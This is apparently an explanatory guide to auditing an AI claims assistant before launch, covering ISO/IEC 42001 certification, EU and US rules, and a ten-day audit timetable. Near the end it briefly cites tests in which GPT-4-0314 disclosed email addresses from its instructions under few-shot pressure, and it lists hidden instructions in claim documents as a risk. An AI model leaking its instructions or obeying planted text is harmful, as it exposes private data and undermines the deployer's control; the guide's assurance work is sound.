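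Accreditation bodies check that certifiers follow these rules. According to Sigman, they review the certifier's procedures and staff and observe an audit in person. Firms without accreditation can also issue certificates, which causes confusion. Before the final draft had come out, one organisation claimed to be the first to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

Accredited certification for AI is still fairly new. BSI, a large certification firm, already had British and Dutch accreditation and added US accreditation in March 2026 (BSI, 2026). The accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had accredited only four certifiers by September (Lagonsin, 2026). There appears to be no official count of certified organisations. ISO's survey for 2024 includes 96,709 certificates for ISO/IEC 27001 but does not list ISO/IEC 42001 (summarised in Global STD, 2025).

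### How the standard matches the NIST framework

An organisation that uses both the NIST AI Risk Management Framework and ISO/IEC 42001 can reuse some of its work. NIST has published a crosswalk, a table that matches the framework's subcategories with the standard's clauses and controls. The crosswalk is based on the standard's final draft and uses the numbering of Annex B, which gives guidance on each control in Annex A, so "B.10.3" in the table corresponds to control A.10.3.

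Some entries match closely. Govern 6.1 calls for policies on third-party risks, and the crosswalk pairs it with two controls, "Allocating responsibilities" and "Suppliers". A written procedure for choosing and monitoring the scan reader's vendor, and a contract that sets out each party's responsibilities, would be good evidence under both frameworks. NIST also mentions infringement of intellectual property, which is not in either ISO heading.

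The match for fairness is looser. Measure 2.11 calls for an evaluation of bias, while the corresponding controls are about assessing a system's effects on individuals, groups and society. The insurer could assess how wrongful refusals might harm poorer neighbourhoods without measuring whether the assistant refuses more valid claims there, or measure the difference without considering what it means for the people affected. The auditors should ask for both the measurement and the impact assessment.

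The crosswalk spreads Manage 1.1, the decision on whether to go ahead with a system, over five controls: three on the use of AI, one on responsible design and development, and one on testing. A certified company may therefore have many related documents but no signed decision to launch. The control on deployment also seems relevant, but the crosswalk does not list it under Manage 1.1.

The crosswalk also has some careless mistakes. For instance, it lists the testing control twice under Manage 1.1 and has two separate entries for Govern 5.2. It is useful for finding documents, but a match in the table does not prove that two requirements are equivalent.

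### What a certificate tells a rapid auditor

The insurer's three auditors should first read the scope of its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate covers the fraud system and the chatbot but not the claims assistant, so it provides no evidence that anyone outside the company has examined that assistant.

Such limits on what a certificate covers are normal. When Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certification in November 2024, it named four AI services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. The advertising-measurement company IAS extended its certificate to the AI in two more products in early 2026, according to MediaNews4U's *IAS earns annual ISO 42001:2023 recertification for AI management* (2026). Before then, a customer who had seen only the word "certified" could easily have assumed that the certificate already covered those products.

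Even if the certificate covered the assistant, it would not include the 2% error rate or the 60% of mistakes that handlers catch, because it does not report how often a system fails. AWS passed its first surveillance audit in November 2025 with no findings, which is a good result for its management system but does not show how often Textract misreads a repair bill.

Certification auditors also work from samples, and at the closing meeting they must tell the client that this makes their conclusions uncertain. The certificate must include a statement that it does not authorise the labelling of products or services. The insurer would therefore break the rules by advertising an "ISO 42001-certified claims assistant". The audit also does not check legal compliance. European standards bodies adopted the standard as EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 in March, as iTeh Standards' *March 2026* (2026) notes, but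 a certificate does not by itself show that a system complies with the EU AI Act.

The certificate can still save the auditors time. A certified insurer should already have a risk method, an impact-assessment procedure, a list of responsible people and reports from earlier audits. On the first morning, the auditors can ask for the assessments of the claims assistant that the insurer made using those methods, and if there are none, that is an important finding.

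They should also read the audit report behind the certificate, because some compliance reports are poor. The clearest official warning concerns SOC 2 reports, in which an accountant examines a service company's controls over matters such as security and privacy. In May 2026, the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA), the US accountancy body, told its peer reviewers to look for firms that used identical reports, risk assessments, sample sizes and tests for different SOC 2 clients. The Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* explains that such work does not meet professional standards. Reviewers who see warning signs, such as unreasonably short timelines, may compare about five of a firm's engagements, since the copying may not be visible in one.

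In spring 2026, an anonymous whistleblower alleged that Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, had fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 27001 and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks, according to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve's founders deny this and called the reports a "coordinated smear campaign", according to MIT's newspaper, The Tech (2026). The accusations are contested and do not involve ISO/IEC 42001, so they are not evidence that its certificates are unreliable.

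The AICPA's warning suggests that auditors should give little weight to an audit report that could describe any company. A good report on the insurer should refer to its fraud system, its investigators and the six files with no reason in them.

### The case for certification

Certification firms have an interest in promoting certification. Sigman lists greater trust, better risk management and a competitive advantage among its benefits, but gives no data on whether certified organisations cause less harm. As with the NIST framework, there appears to be no good study of this. There is clearer evidence that customers want certification. According to Sigman, Microsoft requires it from some suppliers whose uses of AI are high-risk. This gives those suppliers a strong reason to get certified, but not necessarily to do more than the minimum.

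The better argument for certification is that it makes it harder for a company to neglect dull but important work. Someone has to be responsible for each risk, keep the records and explain to an outside auditor why a control is missing. One audit can also serve many customers, who would otherwise each have to send their own auditors or rely on the company's word.

Another advantage of certification over a ten-day audit is that the certifier comes back. Handlers who catch 60% of the assistant's mistakes at launch might catch only 40% a year later, once they are used to trusting it. By then the three internal auditors will probably be busy with other work. If the certificate's scope included the assistant, a surveillance auditor could ask for the latest figures and record a nonconformity if the insurer had promised to collect them but had not.

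## Laws and sector rules that require checks before launch

An organisation can choose whether to follow the NIST framework or seek an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but it must obey the law. The three auditors therefore need a list of the insurer's legal duties on their first morning. Even if the claims assistant met the risk committee's limit, launching it could be illegal if nobody had completed a required assessment.

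Which rules apply depends mostly on where the affected people are, which sector the organisation works in, what it will use the system for, and whether it is the provider, the deployer or both. The location of its offices matters much less. For example, the EU AI Act covers providers that put AI systems into service in the EU even if they are established elsewhere (Osborne Clarke, 2026, text with the latest amendments marked).

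Suppose all the insurer's customers live in the EU. The auditors' first draft might look like this:

| Trigger | Rule | Documents to ask for | Does it cover the assistant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling personal data in a way likely to put people in the EU at high risk | General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | Data protection impact assessment | Almost certainly |
| An EU financial company relying on outside technology services | Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) | Register of suppliers; contracts with the required terms | Yes, if the vendor hosts the scan reader |
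| Staff working with AI in the EU | AI Act, Article 4 | Records of training | Yes |
| A use on the AI Act's high-risk list | AI Act | Technical documentation; declaration of conformity | No |
| Certain high-risk uses by public bodies, lenders, and life or health insurers | AI Act, Article 27 | Fundamental rights impact assessment | No |
| High-impact decisions by a US federal agency | White House budget office memorandum M-25-21 | Test results; impact assessment | No |
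| Important decisions about people in Colorado | Colorado SB 26-189 | Notices; a procedure for human review | No |
| Screening job candidates in New York City | Local Law 144 | Independent bias audit | No |

### Why the claims assistant is not high-risk in the EU

The AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It sets strict requirements for high-risk systems and lighter transparency requirements for some others, including chatbots. A chatbot's provider must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. That rule covers the chatbot on the insurer's website but not an assistant used only by claims handlers. The Act sets few requirements for most other systems. It has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

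A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may be a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, or a safety component of one. Or its purpose may be listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as hiring, education, credit, policing and border control. For insurance, Annex III covers only risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance, so it does not include deciding home insurance claims.

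The AI Act classifies systems by purpose instead of error rate because legislators had to classify them before anyone had tested them. A health insurer's pricing tool is therefore on the high-risk list even if it never makes a mistake, while the assistant is not on the list even though it may leave 32 families a month without money they are owed. The auditors should not treat "not high-risk under the AI Act" as a finding that the risk is low.

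If the insurer adapted the assistant to set prices for health cover, this change of purpose would make the insurer the provider of a high-risk system. The insurer would need a risk management process, suitable training and test data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for use, and a design that lets people oversee the system. It would also have to show that the system was accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose.

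Anyone who turns another company's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider and takes on these duties, even without building anything. The EU amended this rule in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The original provider must now give the new one technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing, unless it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. An auditor should check the licence for this exclusion.

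Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that fine-tunes or otherwise modifies a general-purpose model generally becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. Fine-tuning the language model on 60,000 claims almost certainly uses far less.

### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

High-risk systems were due to come under the Act's main requirements in August 2026. The European Union postponed this because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. As of December 2026, the timetable is:

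| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and the duty on AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | A ban on AI systems for making child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent; marking of AI-generated content by systems already on the market before August |
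| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The literacy duty has been weakened. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. For the insurer, this could mean training handlers to spot the assistant's typical mistakes and recording who attended.

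A company that puts a high-risk system into service before the new date in December 2027 does not have to meet the requirements until it significantly changes the system's design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. The exemption spares companies from rebuilding old systems, but it also gives them a reason to launch early. If auditors find that managers are rushing a health-pricing tool to qualify, they should note it in the report. The exemption may not last long, since replacing the language model could well count as a significant change.

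### Self-checks, outside bodies and standards

Before launching a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the EU AI Act's requirements. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, the provider does this itself. It checks its quality management system, compares the technical documentation with the requirements, and confirms that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark and, in most cases, registers the system in an EU database.

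Far fewer cases involve an outside organisation, called a notified body. The European Union notes that, within Annex III, only biometric systems currently come under these bodies, and their providers can check their own systems if they have applied the right standards in full. Makers of regulated products follow the assessment procedure in the law that covers their product, and adding AI does not by itself require them to use a notified body.

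A customer who buys a CE-marked hiring system may therefore be relying entirely on the provider's own checks. The declaration has legal weight, because a provider that breaks its duties risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. The customer's auditors should still ask for the test results behind it.

ISO/IEC 42001 does not give a presumption of conformity with the Act. With that presumption, authorities assume a system meets the requirements a standard covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. Only harmonised standards whose references the EU has published in its Official Journal for this purpose give it. The European standards bodies adopted EN ISO/IEC 42001 in March, but that did not meet this condition. They have been writing a different standard, prEN 18286, for the Act's quality management requirements.

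### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on people's rights before first using it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance.

The assessment describes how the deployer will use the system, for how long and how often, and which groups it is likely to affect. It also sets out the specific harms those groups could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the deployer will do if the harms occur, including how people can complain. The deployer must send the results to the authority that supervises the market.

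The Digital Omnibus reduces the paperwork by letting a deployer refer to its data protection impact assessment or copy parts of it. The EU's AI Office must also produce a template questionnaire.

The insurer does not need this assessment, but its auditors could reuse the headings for the impact assessment that its ISO/IEC 42001 management system already requires. They should add test results, such as the share of wrongful refusals that handlers catch.

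### EU rules that already apply to the assistant

The GDPR is a more urgent concern for the insurer than the AI Act. A company must complete a data protection impact assessment before it systematically evaluates people using automated processing and makes decisions that significantly affect them. If the assessment shows a high risk that the company cannot reduce, it must consult the data protection authority, which has up to eight weeks to give written advice and can extend this by six more. The auditors should read this assessment first, because a consultation alone would take several times longer than the ten days available.

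The GDPR also restricts decisions made solely by automated means if they have legal or similarly significant effects. A decision can fall under this rule even if a human signs off on it. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender drew strongly on the score.

In the test, the insurer's handlers overruled 24 of 40 wrong refusal recommendations. That is too few to meet the risk committee's limit, but it is good evidence that they do more than approve whatever the system recommends. If they had overruled only two, the insurer would have had a legal problem as well as an excessive error rate.

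Under DORA, most insurers must also keep a register of their contracts for outside technology services and include certain terms in them, such as rights to information and a way to leave. In August 2025 the EU's insurance supervisor, EIOPA, published an opinion on AI systems that fall outside the AI Act's banned and high-risk classes. It explains how existing insurance law applies to matters such as fairness, records and human oversight, so it is probably a better source of criteria for the claims assistant than the AI Act.

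Under the Digital Omnibus, companies can now use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect bias in systems that are not high-risk, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data would not be enough. This may help the auditors compare refusals between neighbourhoods, but they may need only addresses for that test, in which case they could not rely on this exception.

### Federal agencies and banks in the United States

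The United States has no general equivalent of the AI Act. Its federal rules mostly depend on who is using the system.

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, sets rules for federal agencies' use of high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Before launch, an agency must test the system under realistic conditions and write an impact assessment, which includes a review by someone who did not help develop the system. An official must also sign to accept the risk. If the vendor will not share its code or model, the agency must test another way, such as by sending the system queries and studying the answers. Agencies had a year to comply or stop using these systems, unless their chief AI officer granted a waiver.

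Bank regulators issue guidance on model risk, the risk of losing money or making bad decisions because of a model. On 17 April 2026 they replaced the 2011 version, SR 11-7, with SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's letter announcing the change, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

A footnote in the Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, such as conventional credit-scoring models. Banks should choose controls for the excluded kinds through their ordinary risk management. The guidance is not enforceable, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor risk management breaks the law or makes the bank unsafe.

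The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the parallel bulletin for national banks, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. Later that year, the OCC partly filled the gap in guidance with a framework for its bank examiners. The framework suggests ranking systems by the consequences of failure, how much authority the bank has given them, and how closely people supervise them. A simple program that can start payments may therefore need stronger controls than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents.

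SR 26-2 does not bind the insurer, but its advice is useful when a deadline is short. Independent checking, or validation, normally comes before first use. If an urgent business need makes this impossible, the Federal Reserve recommends paying more attention to the model's limitations, telling the relevant people about them, and limiting or closely monitoring the model's use. The insurer could, for example, send claims with untested repair bill formats straight to a handler. The auditors should ask what the insurer would lose by waiting, because a launch date chosen by a manager is not in itself an urgent need.

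### Colorado and California

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. It would have required deployers of high-risk systems to run a risk management programme and complete impact assessments, and given some legal protection to companies that followed the NIST framework or ISO/IEC 42001. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a narrower replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

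The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). It focuses on what people are told about a decision and how they can challenge it. A deployer must give notice before using a system that materially influences an important decision and, after a bad outcome, must explain the decision and the system's part in it. The Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, also lists rights to correct false personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision.

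California's rules on automated decisions start on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's law, which covers insurance and applies to organisations of any size, even when a tool only assists a human decision. California's rules do not list insurance and cover only systems that substantially replace human judgement. To count as involved, a human reviewer in California must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. This is a good test for the insurer's handlers too, although California's rules do not apply to them.

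Colorado companies have had little time to prepare. The state published draft rules on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, Crenshaw (2026) asked in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* for at least 12 months between the final rules and the first duties. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations". As the Chamber points out, this statement does not bind the office. But until 2030 the law generally gives companies 60 days to fix an alleged violation before the attorney general can act, so an honest mistake in January is unlikely to ruin a company.

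### Voluntary testing of the most capable models

The US government also examines some frontier models by agreement with their developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, made new testing agreements in May 2026. An executive order in June provided for developers to voluntarily give the government early access to models for up to 30 days. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models suggests a similar period, 20 business days, for most evaluations.

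These arrangements place no duties on the insurer, which does not develop frontier models.

### New York's compulsory audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

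The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 30% of men and 18% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply. But a rejected candidate might use that result in a discrimination lawsuit.

Few employers have published audit reports or notices to candidates. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might. The students found 18 audit reports, posted by fewer than 5% of the employers, and 13 notices to candidates.

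The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used hiring software. Others could decide that their tool did not substantially assist a decision, and they did not have to tell anyone or write down why. The researchers called this "null compliance" because an outsider cannot distinguish an employer that is exempt from one that is ignoring the law.

Employers also had reasons not to publish an audit. Publishing one could attract a lawsuit, while the fine was at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. *Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and also blamed vague definitions. The law did not make clear which tools it covered or what made an auditor independent, so employers, vendors and auditors settled these questions in ways that suited them.

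Weak enforcement made this worse. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the city department responsible for the law relied on complaints and had received only two in two years. When auditors called the city's helpline with test complaints, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

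Relying on complaints was a poor choice for this law in particular, because rejected candidates rarely know that software was involved, and non-compliant employers leave out the notice that should have told them.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider that thinks its system is exempt despite having a use listed in Annex III must document its reasons and register the system before launch, and authorities can ask to see the assessment. These duties don't apply to a system like the claims assistant, whose use is not listed there. The insurer's auditors should still write a short note recording their reasoning, the version of the law they used, and the changes that would reopen the question, such as a move into health insurance.

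## How a rapid audit is run, day by day

No standard defines a rapid AI audit. Kim and colleagues concluded from interviews that organisations assess AI against inconsistent and largely private standards. According to NTIA's *AI System Evaluations*, a 2024 US government report, respondents to a public consultation disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before the criteria were settled. Some feared "audit-washing", in which a company uses a weak audit to make a bad system look respectable.

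Ten days is also short by the standards of internal auditors. The rapid assurance reviews that Gomez and colleagues describe take six to eight weeks, and even those give only limited assurance. The ten-day procedure below combines steps that organisations have used separately in information security, internal audit and AI assurance. No study appears to have examined how well the steps work together at this speed.

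### Mozilla's half-hour assessment

Security teams have long had more projects to review than people to review them. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, deals with this through a short meeting about each online service. Mozilla's *Rapid Risk Assessment* sets a target of 30 minutes and a limit of 60, and a first meeting that runs over the limit counts as a failure. Usually only two people attend, a security analyst and someone who knows the service. They work through a shared document:

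1. **Owner (1 minute).** They write down who would decide to turn the service off in an emergency.
2. **Service notes (5 minutes).** The analyst asks what the service does, then explains it back until the owner agrees with the description.
3. **Data dictionary (5–10 minutes).** They list and classify all the data the service stores, processes or can merely reach.
4. **Worst cases (5–10 minutes).** They ask what would happen if all the data became public (confidentiality), if it were wrong (integrity), or if the data or service disappeared (availability).
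5. **Recommendations (5 minutes).** They list possible improvements and rate how much each would help.

Each worst case gets an impact level of low, medium, high or maximum. Complaints by email count as medium, technical press coverage as high, and mainstream news coverage as maximum. A problem that takes up less than a day of a small team's time is low, and one that takes up more than a week is maximum.

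For the claims assistant, a leak of the 60,000 training claims would probably make the news, so its impact would be rated maximum. A scan reader that drops decimal points is an integrity failure. Mozilla's scale works less well here because it mainly measures trouble for the organisation. If 32 families were wrongly refused each month but only sent angry emails, the reputational impact would be only medium. Mozilla's older page *Security/Risk management* also notes that the method does not record legal impact. Auditors who use the scale for an AI system should add harm to customers and breaches of the law.

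Mozilla defines risk as impact multiplied by likelihood, but participants spend little of the meeting on likelihood. Mozilla explains that impact stays fairly stable until someone redesigns the service or adds new kinds of data, while likelihood can change overnight when someone discovers a new vulnerability. People can also easily spend half an hour on "what if" questions. The analyst does ask about past incidents, but Mozilla warns that a likelihood rated "low" in the meeting may really be higher.

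The analyst also postpones detailed discussion of controls, because checking whether they work takes too long. Owners want to explain why the disaster could never happen, and Mozilla advises analysts to step in after about a minute.

Mozilla says the assessment is not an audit. The analyst mostly records what the owner says and does not test it. If any impact is high or maximum, the analyst proposes a fuller study of possible attacks and a penetration test, in which specialists try to break in. The insurer's auditors can likewise use the meeting to decide what to examine.

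### Cisco's twenty questions

The network equipment company Cisco wanted an even quicker method that a security specialist could complete in a few minutes. In Cisco's *Risk Triage and Prototyping in Information Security Engagements*, the business owner answers ten questions about how important a project and its data are, and a security architect answers ten more about how easily an attack would succeed. Cisco assumes that attacks will happen instead of estimating how likely they are.

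Each set of answers produces a score of up to 100, and the average of the two scores places the project in one of five risk levels, each with fixed consequences. At the lowest level, the security team can leave the project alone. At the highest, a vice president must sign a letter accepting the risk, and the project needs a source code review and a new assessment after six months.

In 2004, a project team wanted to put sensitive data on servers in a part of Cisco's network exposed to the internet. The project scored 86 for business risk and 93 for technical risk. The average of 89.5 made it a "severe" risk, and Cisco did not allow severe-risk projects in that part of the network. The team switched to less sensitive data and to servers that already met the security rules. The new scores were 67 and 51, an average of 59, and the project went live as a moderate risk.

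Of the projects that Cisco scored at both the start and the end of one quarter, 71% had lower risk scores at the end, and none had higher ones. This is weak evidence that the method prevented break-ins, because the security team answered half the questions itself and used the falling scores to show managers its value.

Averaging the business and technical scores is a more serious problem, because a low technical score can make a serious business risk look moderate. In Cisco's example, a project with a business score of 80 and a technical score of 30 averages 55, or moderate, which Cisco considers a good balance. But a claims assistant on very secure servers can still refuse valid claims.

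### The ten-day timetable

The insurer's three auditors could divide their 30 person-days like this:

| Days | Step | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Scope, stop rules and risk tier | Launch plan, system diagram, risk tolerance | A signed page on scope; a risk tier |
| 1–2 | Evidence request and cuts to scope | List of documents and access needed | A log of evidence and gaps; a work plan |
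| 3–5 | Parallel work on model, data and suppliers; interviews | Working copy of the assistant, claims, contracts, staff time | First results |
| End of 5 | Mid-point review | First results | A revised plan |
| 6–7 | More work on the largest risks | The revised plan | Evidence for the main findings |
| 8–9 | Findings put to the owner | Draft findings | Corrected findings and the owner's reply |
| 10 | Decision meeting | Final findings and a list of what nobody examined | A signed decision |

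### Day 1: scope, stop rules and tier

The scope names the version of the assistant, its intended use, the criteria and the person who will decide on the launch. That person signs the scope. A common mistake is to describe only the language model and leave out the scan reader and the handlers. Another is to let the engineers keep improving the assistant, so that the version tested on day 4 is not the one that goes live. The engineers should freeze the version or report every change.

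Stop rules fix in advance what will happen if something goes badly wrong. The insurer might agree on these:

- If the auditors cannot run the assistant by the end of day 3, they stop and report that they had inadequate access.
- If nobody has completed the data protection impact assessment, the launch waits.
- If the auditors find a fault that could cause serious harm, such as one customer's claim appearing in another's file, they tell the decision-maker the same day.

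Managers will find it much easier to accept these rules on day 1 than on day 9, when a rule might make them miss their launch date.

The risk tier determines how much scrutiny the system needs. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, score AI agents from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions. ARC is for agents, which can plan and take actions, but it also covers systems that only advise people. The auditors can group the dimensions under three questions:

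| Question | The assistant's scores |
|---|---|
| How much harm could it do? | Scale of harm 3, data sensitivity 3, reversibility 2 |
| How much can it do alone? | Decision scope 2; autonomy, authority to act, knock-on effects and control of other agents 1 each |
| How far does it reach? | Access to other systems 3, ways for data to leave 2; memory and build-up of data 1 each |

The scores total 21, an average of 1.75. That average would normally put a system in the middle tier, but under ARC a single score of 3, or full autonomy, puts it in the top tier. Unlike Cisco, Liu and colleagues do not let low scores offset a high one.

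This is sensible, but it makes the tiers rather crude. Of the seven typical systems that Liu and colleagues scored as illustrations, four landed in the top tier and none in the bottom. An advisory system ranked above an agent that processes transactions such as payments and claims, because they assumed that only the advisory system handled regulated data. They also concede that different people will score the same system differently. Two of the auditors should therefore score the assistant separately and compare their answers. The auditors will probably learn more from which dimensions scored 3 than from the tier.

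### Days 1 and 2: the evidence request

The auditors should request documents on the first afternoon, with a deadline at the end of day 2. They should ask for documents that already exist, because one written overnight for the audit is poor evidence of what people were doing last month. In CDDO's *Reference Operating Model*, a UK government guide for public services that use AI, every document has a named owner, which helps in a short audit because the auditors know whom to call.

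The minimum for the insurer is short:

| Evidence | What to conclude if it is missing |
|---|---|
| Diagram of the system, with versions | The auditors draw one; their findings cover only the version they saw |
| Risk tolerance and the name of the decision-maker | They can report an error rate but cannot say whether it is acceptable |
| Data protection impact assessment | The launch waits |
| Access to the working assistant | They can draw no conclusion about its performance |
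| Earlier test results | They assume nobody tested it and rely only on their own tests |
| Record of where the training claims came from, and a sample | They cannot say whether the data is suitable or lawful to use |
| Contracts and licences | They assume no right to support, notice of changes or further use |
| Handlers' review rules and decisions | They give human review no credit: 80 wrongful refusals a month, not 20 |
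| Plan for monitoring and switching off | The insurer must write and test one before launch |

The log should show whether a missing document does not exist or someone declined to provide it. If the gaps are large enough, the auditors should say they cannot reach a conclusion. Kim and colleagues include "inadequate access" among their four overall grades, so an organisation cannot get a better grade by withholding evidence.

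Mozilla's *Standard levels* labels a risk "unknown" when there isn't enough data to rate it. Mozilla does not treat these risks as high by default, because warnings lose credibility when the risk later turns out to be low. This approach works for a service whose owner can gather the data next week. Before a launch, auditors can still use the label, but they should not assume that an unproven control works.

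According to Gomez and colleagues, policies show what an organisation intends, and procedures show how its controls are supposed to work. Auditors need interviews, incident records and observation to find out whether people follow them. Equifax, a credit agency, had risk registers and written procedures before its 2017 data breach but had failed to fix a known vulnerability.

Records can also be genuine but incomplete. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes a company that checked thousands of web addresses and set aside 82 because its readings of them might be partial. Of those readings, 74 had stopped at exactly the tool's size limit. The insurer's claims export could fail in the same way. For every file, the auditors should ask whether the export finished, which claims it was drawn from and what somebody left out.

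The request also reaches the engineers while they are busy finishing the assistant, so a list of nine items will probably get better answers than a list of ninety.

### How to cut the scope

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), published by the audit firm Eticas, states that a comprehensive audit typically covers five to twelve broad categories of risk and ten to thirty subcategories. The current version of the taxonomy has only ten categories, so an audit based on it cannot cover twelve. It has 70 subcategories, each narrow enough for a single test method.

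The insurer's auditors have 15 person-days for fieldwork from day 3 to day 7. If interviews take three of those person-days, 96 hours remain, enough for just over three hours on each of thirty subcategories or more than nine hours on each of ten. The auditors should therefore stay close to ten. The Eticas figures come from the firm's own work on more than 50 systems and describe how much auditors usually cover, which may not be how much is enough.

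To choose the ten, the auditors can ask whether a failure could break the law or push harm above the insurer's tolerance, and whether they can get useful evidence in time. They might keep these:

- wrongful refusals
- misread scans
- differences between neighbourhoods
- leaks of personal data
- hidden instructions in claim documents
- the origin of the model
- the quality of the training claims
- changes by the vendor
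- review by handlers
- the means of switching the assistant off

Energy use and copyright would go on the list of things nobody examined, with a reason for each. A serious risk that is impossible to test in ten days also belongs near the top of that list, where the decision-maker will see it.

The taxonomy also lists the stage at which auditors can best assess each risk, so a team can filter out risks that do not suit a pre-launch review. But Galdon Clavell and colleagues list worse outcomes for protected groups as a risk to assess during deployment and monitoring. A team that applied the filter mechanically might therefore drop fairness from a pre-launch audit, even though the insurer has thousands of old claims to test it on.

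### Days 3 to 5: parallel work and interviews

One auditor tests the assistant, another examines the training claims and the policy store, and the third reads contracts and questions the scan reader's vendor. Each needs working access on the first morning, and there must be enough test claims to reveal the errors that matter.

Auditors save time by working in parallel, but they can easily end up running three small audits of separate parts. If the vendor changed the scan reader last week, the auditor reviewing suppliers may know about it while the auditor testing the assistant is still trying to explain strange repair bills. A 15-minute meeting at the end of each day is probably enough to prevent this.

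Kim and colleagues interview leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users and members of affected communities. In their two trial cases, interviews lasted one to two hours. For the insurer, eight 90-minute interviews with two auditors present would take 24 hours of auditors' time, or three person-days. The interviewees should include at least two handlers and someone who hears from customers, such as a complaints adviser.

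In the trials, people could not always explain earlier choices, because staff had left and one system had passed through three development teams. The questions were so far from one user's normal work that the user doubted having helped. The insurer's auditors would do better to ask a handler to open the last refusal and show how they checked it than to ask about "human oversight".

Interviews are easier to arrange than tests and can take up all the time available. Kim and colleagues did not collect the data, performance results or documentation of either system in their two trials. An insurer's auditors who did the same would learn what handlers think of the assistant, but not how often it is wrong.

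### The mid-point review

At the end of day 5, the auditors compare their results with the plan. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge, and the end of day 5 is the last good opportunity to do so in a ten-day audit.

By now the auditors have found the ten wrongful refusals in their 500 old claims, so the assistant can stay within its limit only if handlers catch at least three-quarters of its mistakes. Nobody has measured how many they catch. The auditors drop their planned two person-days of work on training records and project minutes, and use the time for the test with 40 old claims in the handlers' queue. By the end of day 7, the test shows that handlers catch only 60% of the mistakes.

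Had the auditors kept to the original plan, they might have accepted the managers' figure of 75% and passed the assistant at exactly 20.

Chasing every interesting fault is a mistake. A simple rule is that each new task must replace a specific planned task, which the auditors then list as unexamined. Auditors choosing between very different kinds of risk can also estimate the probable losses in money, as in Hubbard and Seiersen's quantitative "rapid risk audit."

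### Days 8 to 10: findings and decision

For each finding, the auditors state the criterion, the evidence, the likely consequence and how serious it is. They should report the worst result as well as any average. Galdon Clavell and colleagues show why with published tests of GPT-4-0314, an old OpenAI model. The model disclosed email addresses from its instructions in 0% of trials under the easiest conditions, 51% after one example of a disclosure and 84% after three. The 45% average hides both how safe the model seemed at first and how badly it failed under light pressure.

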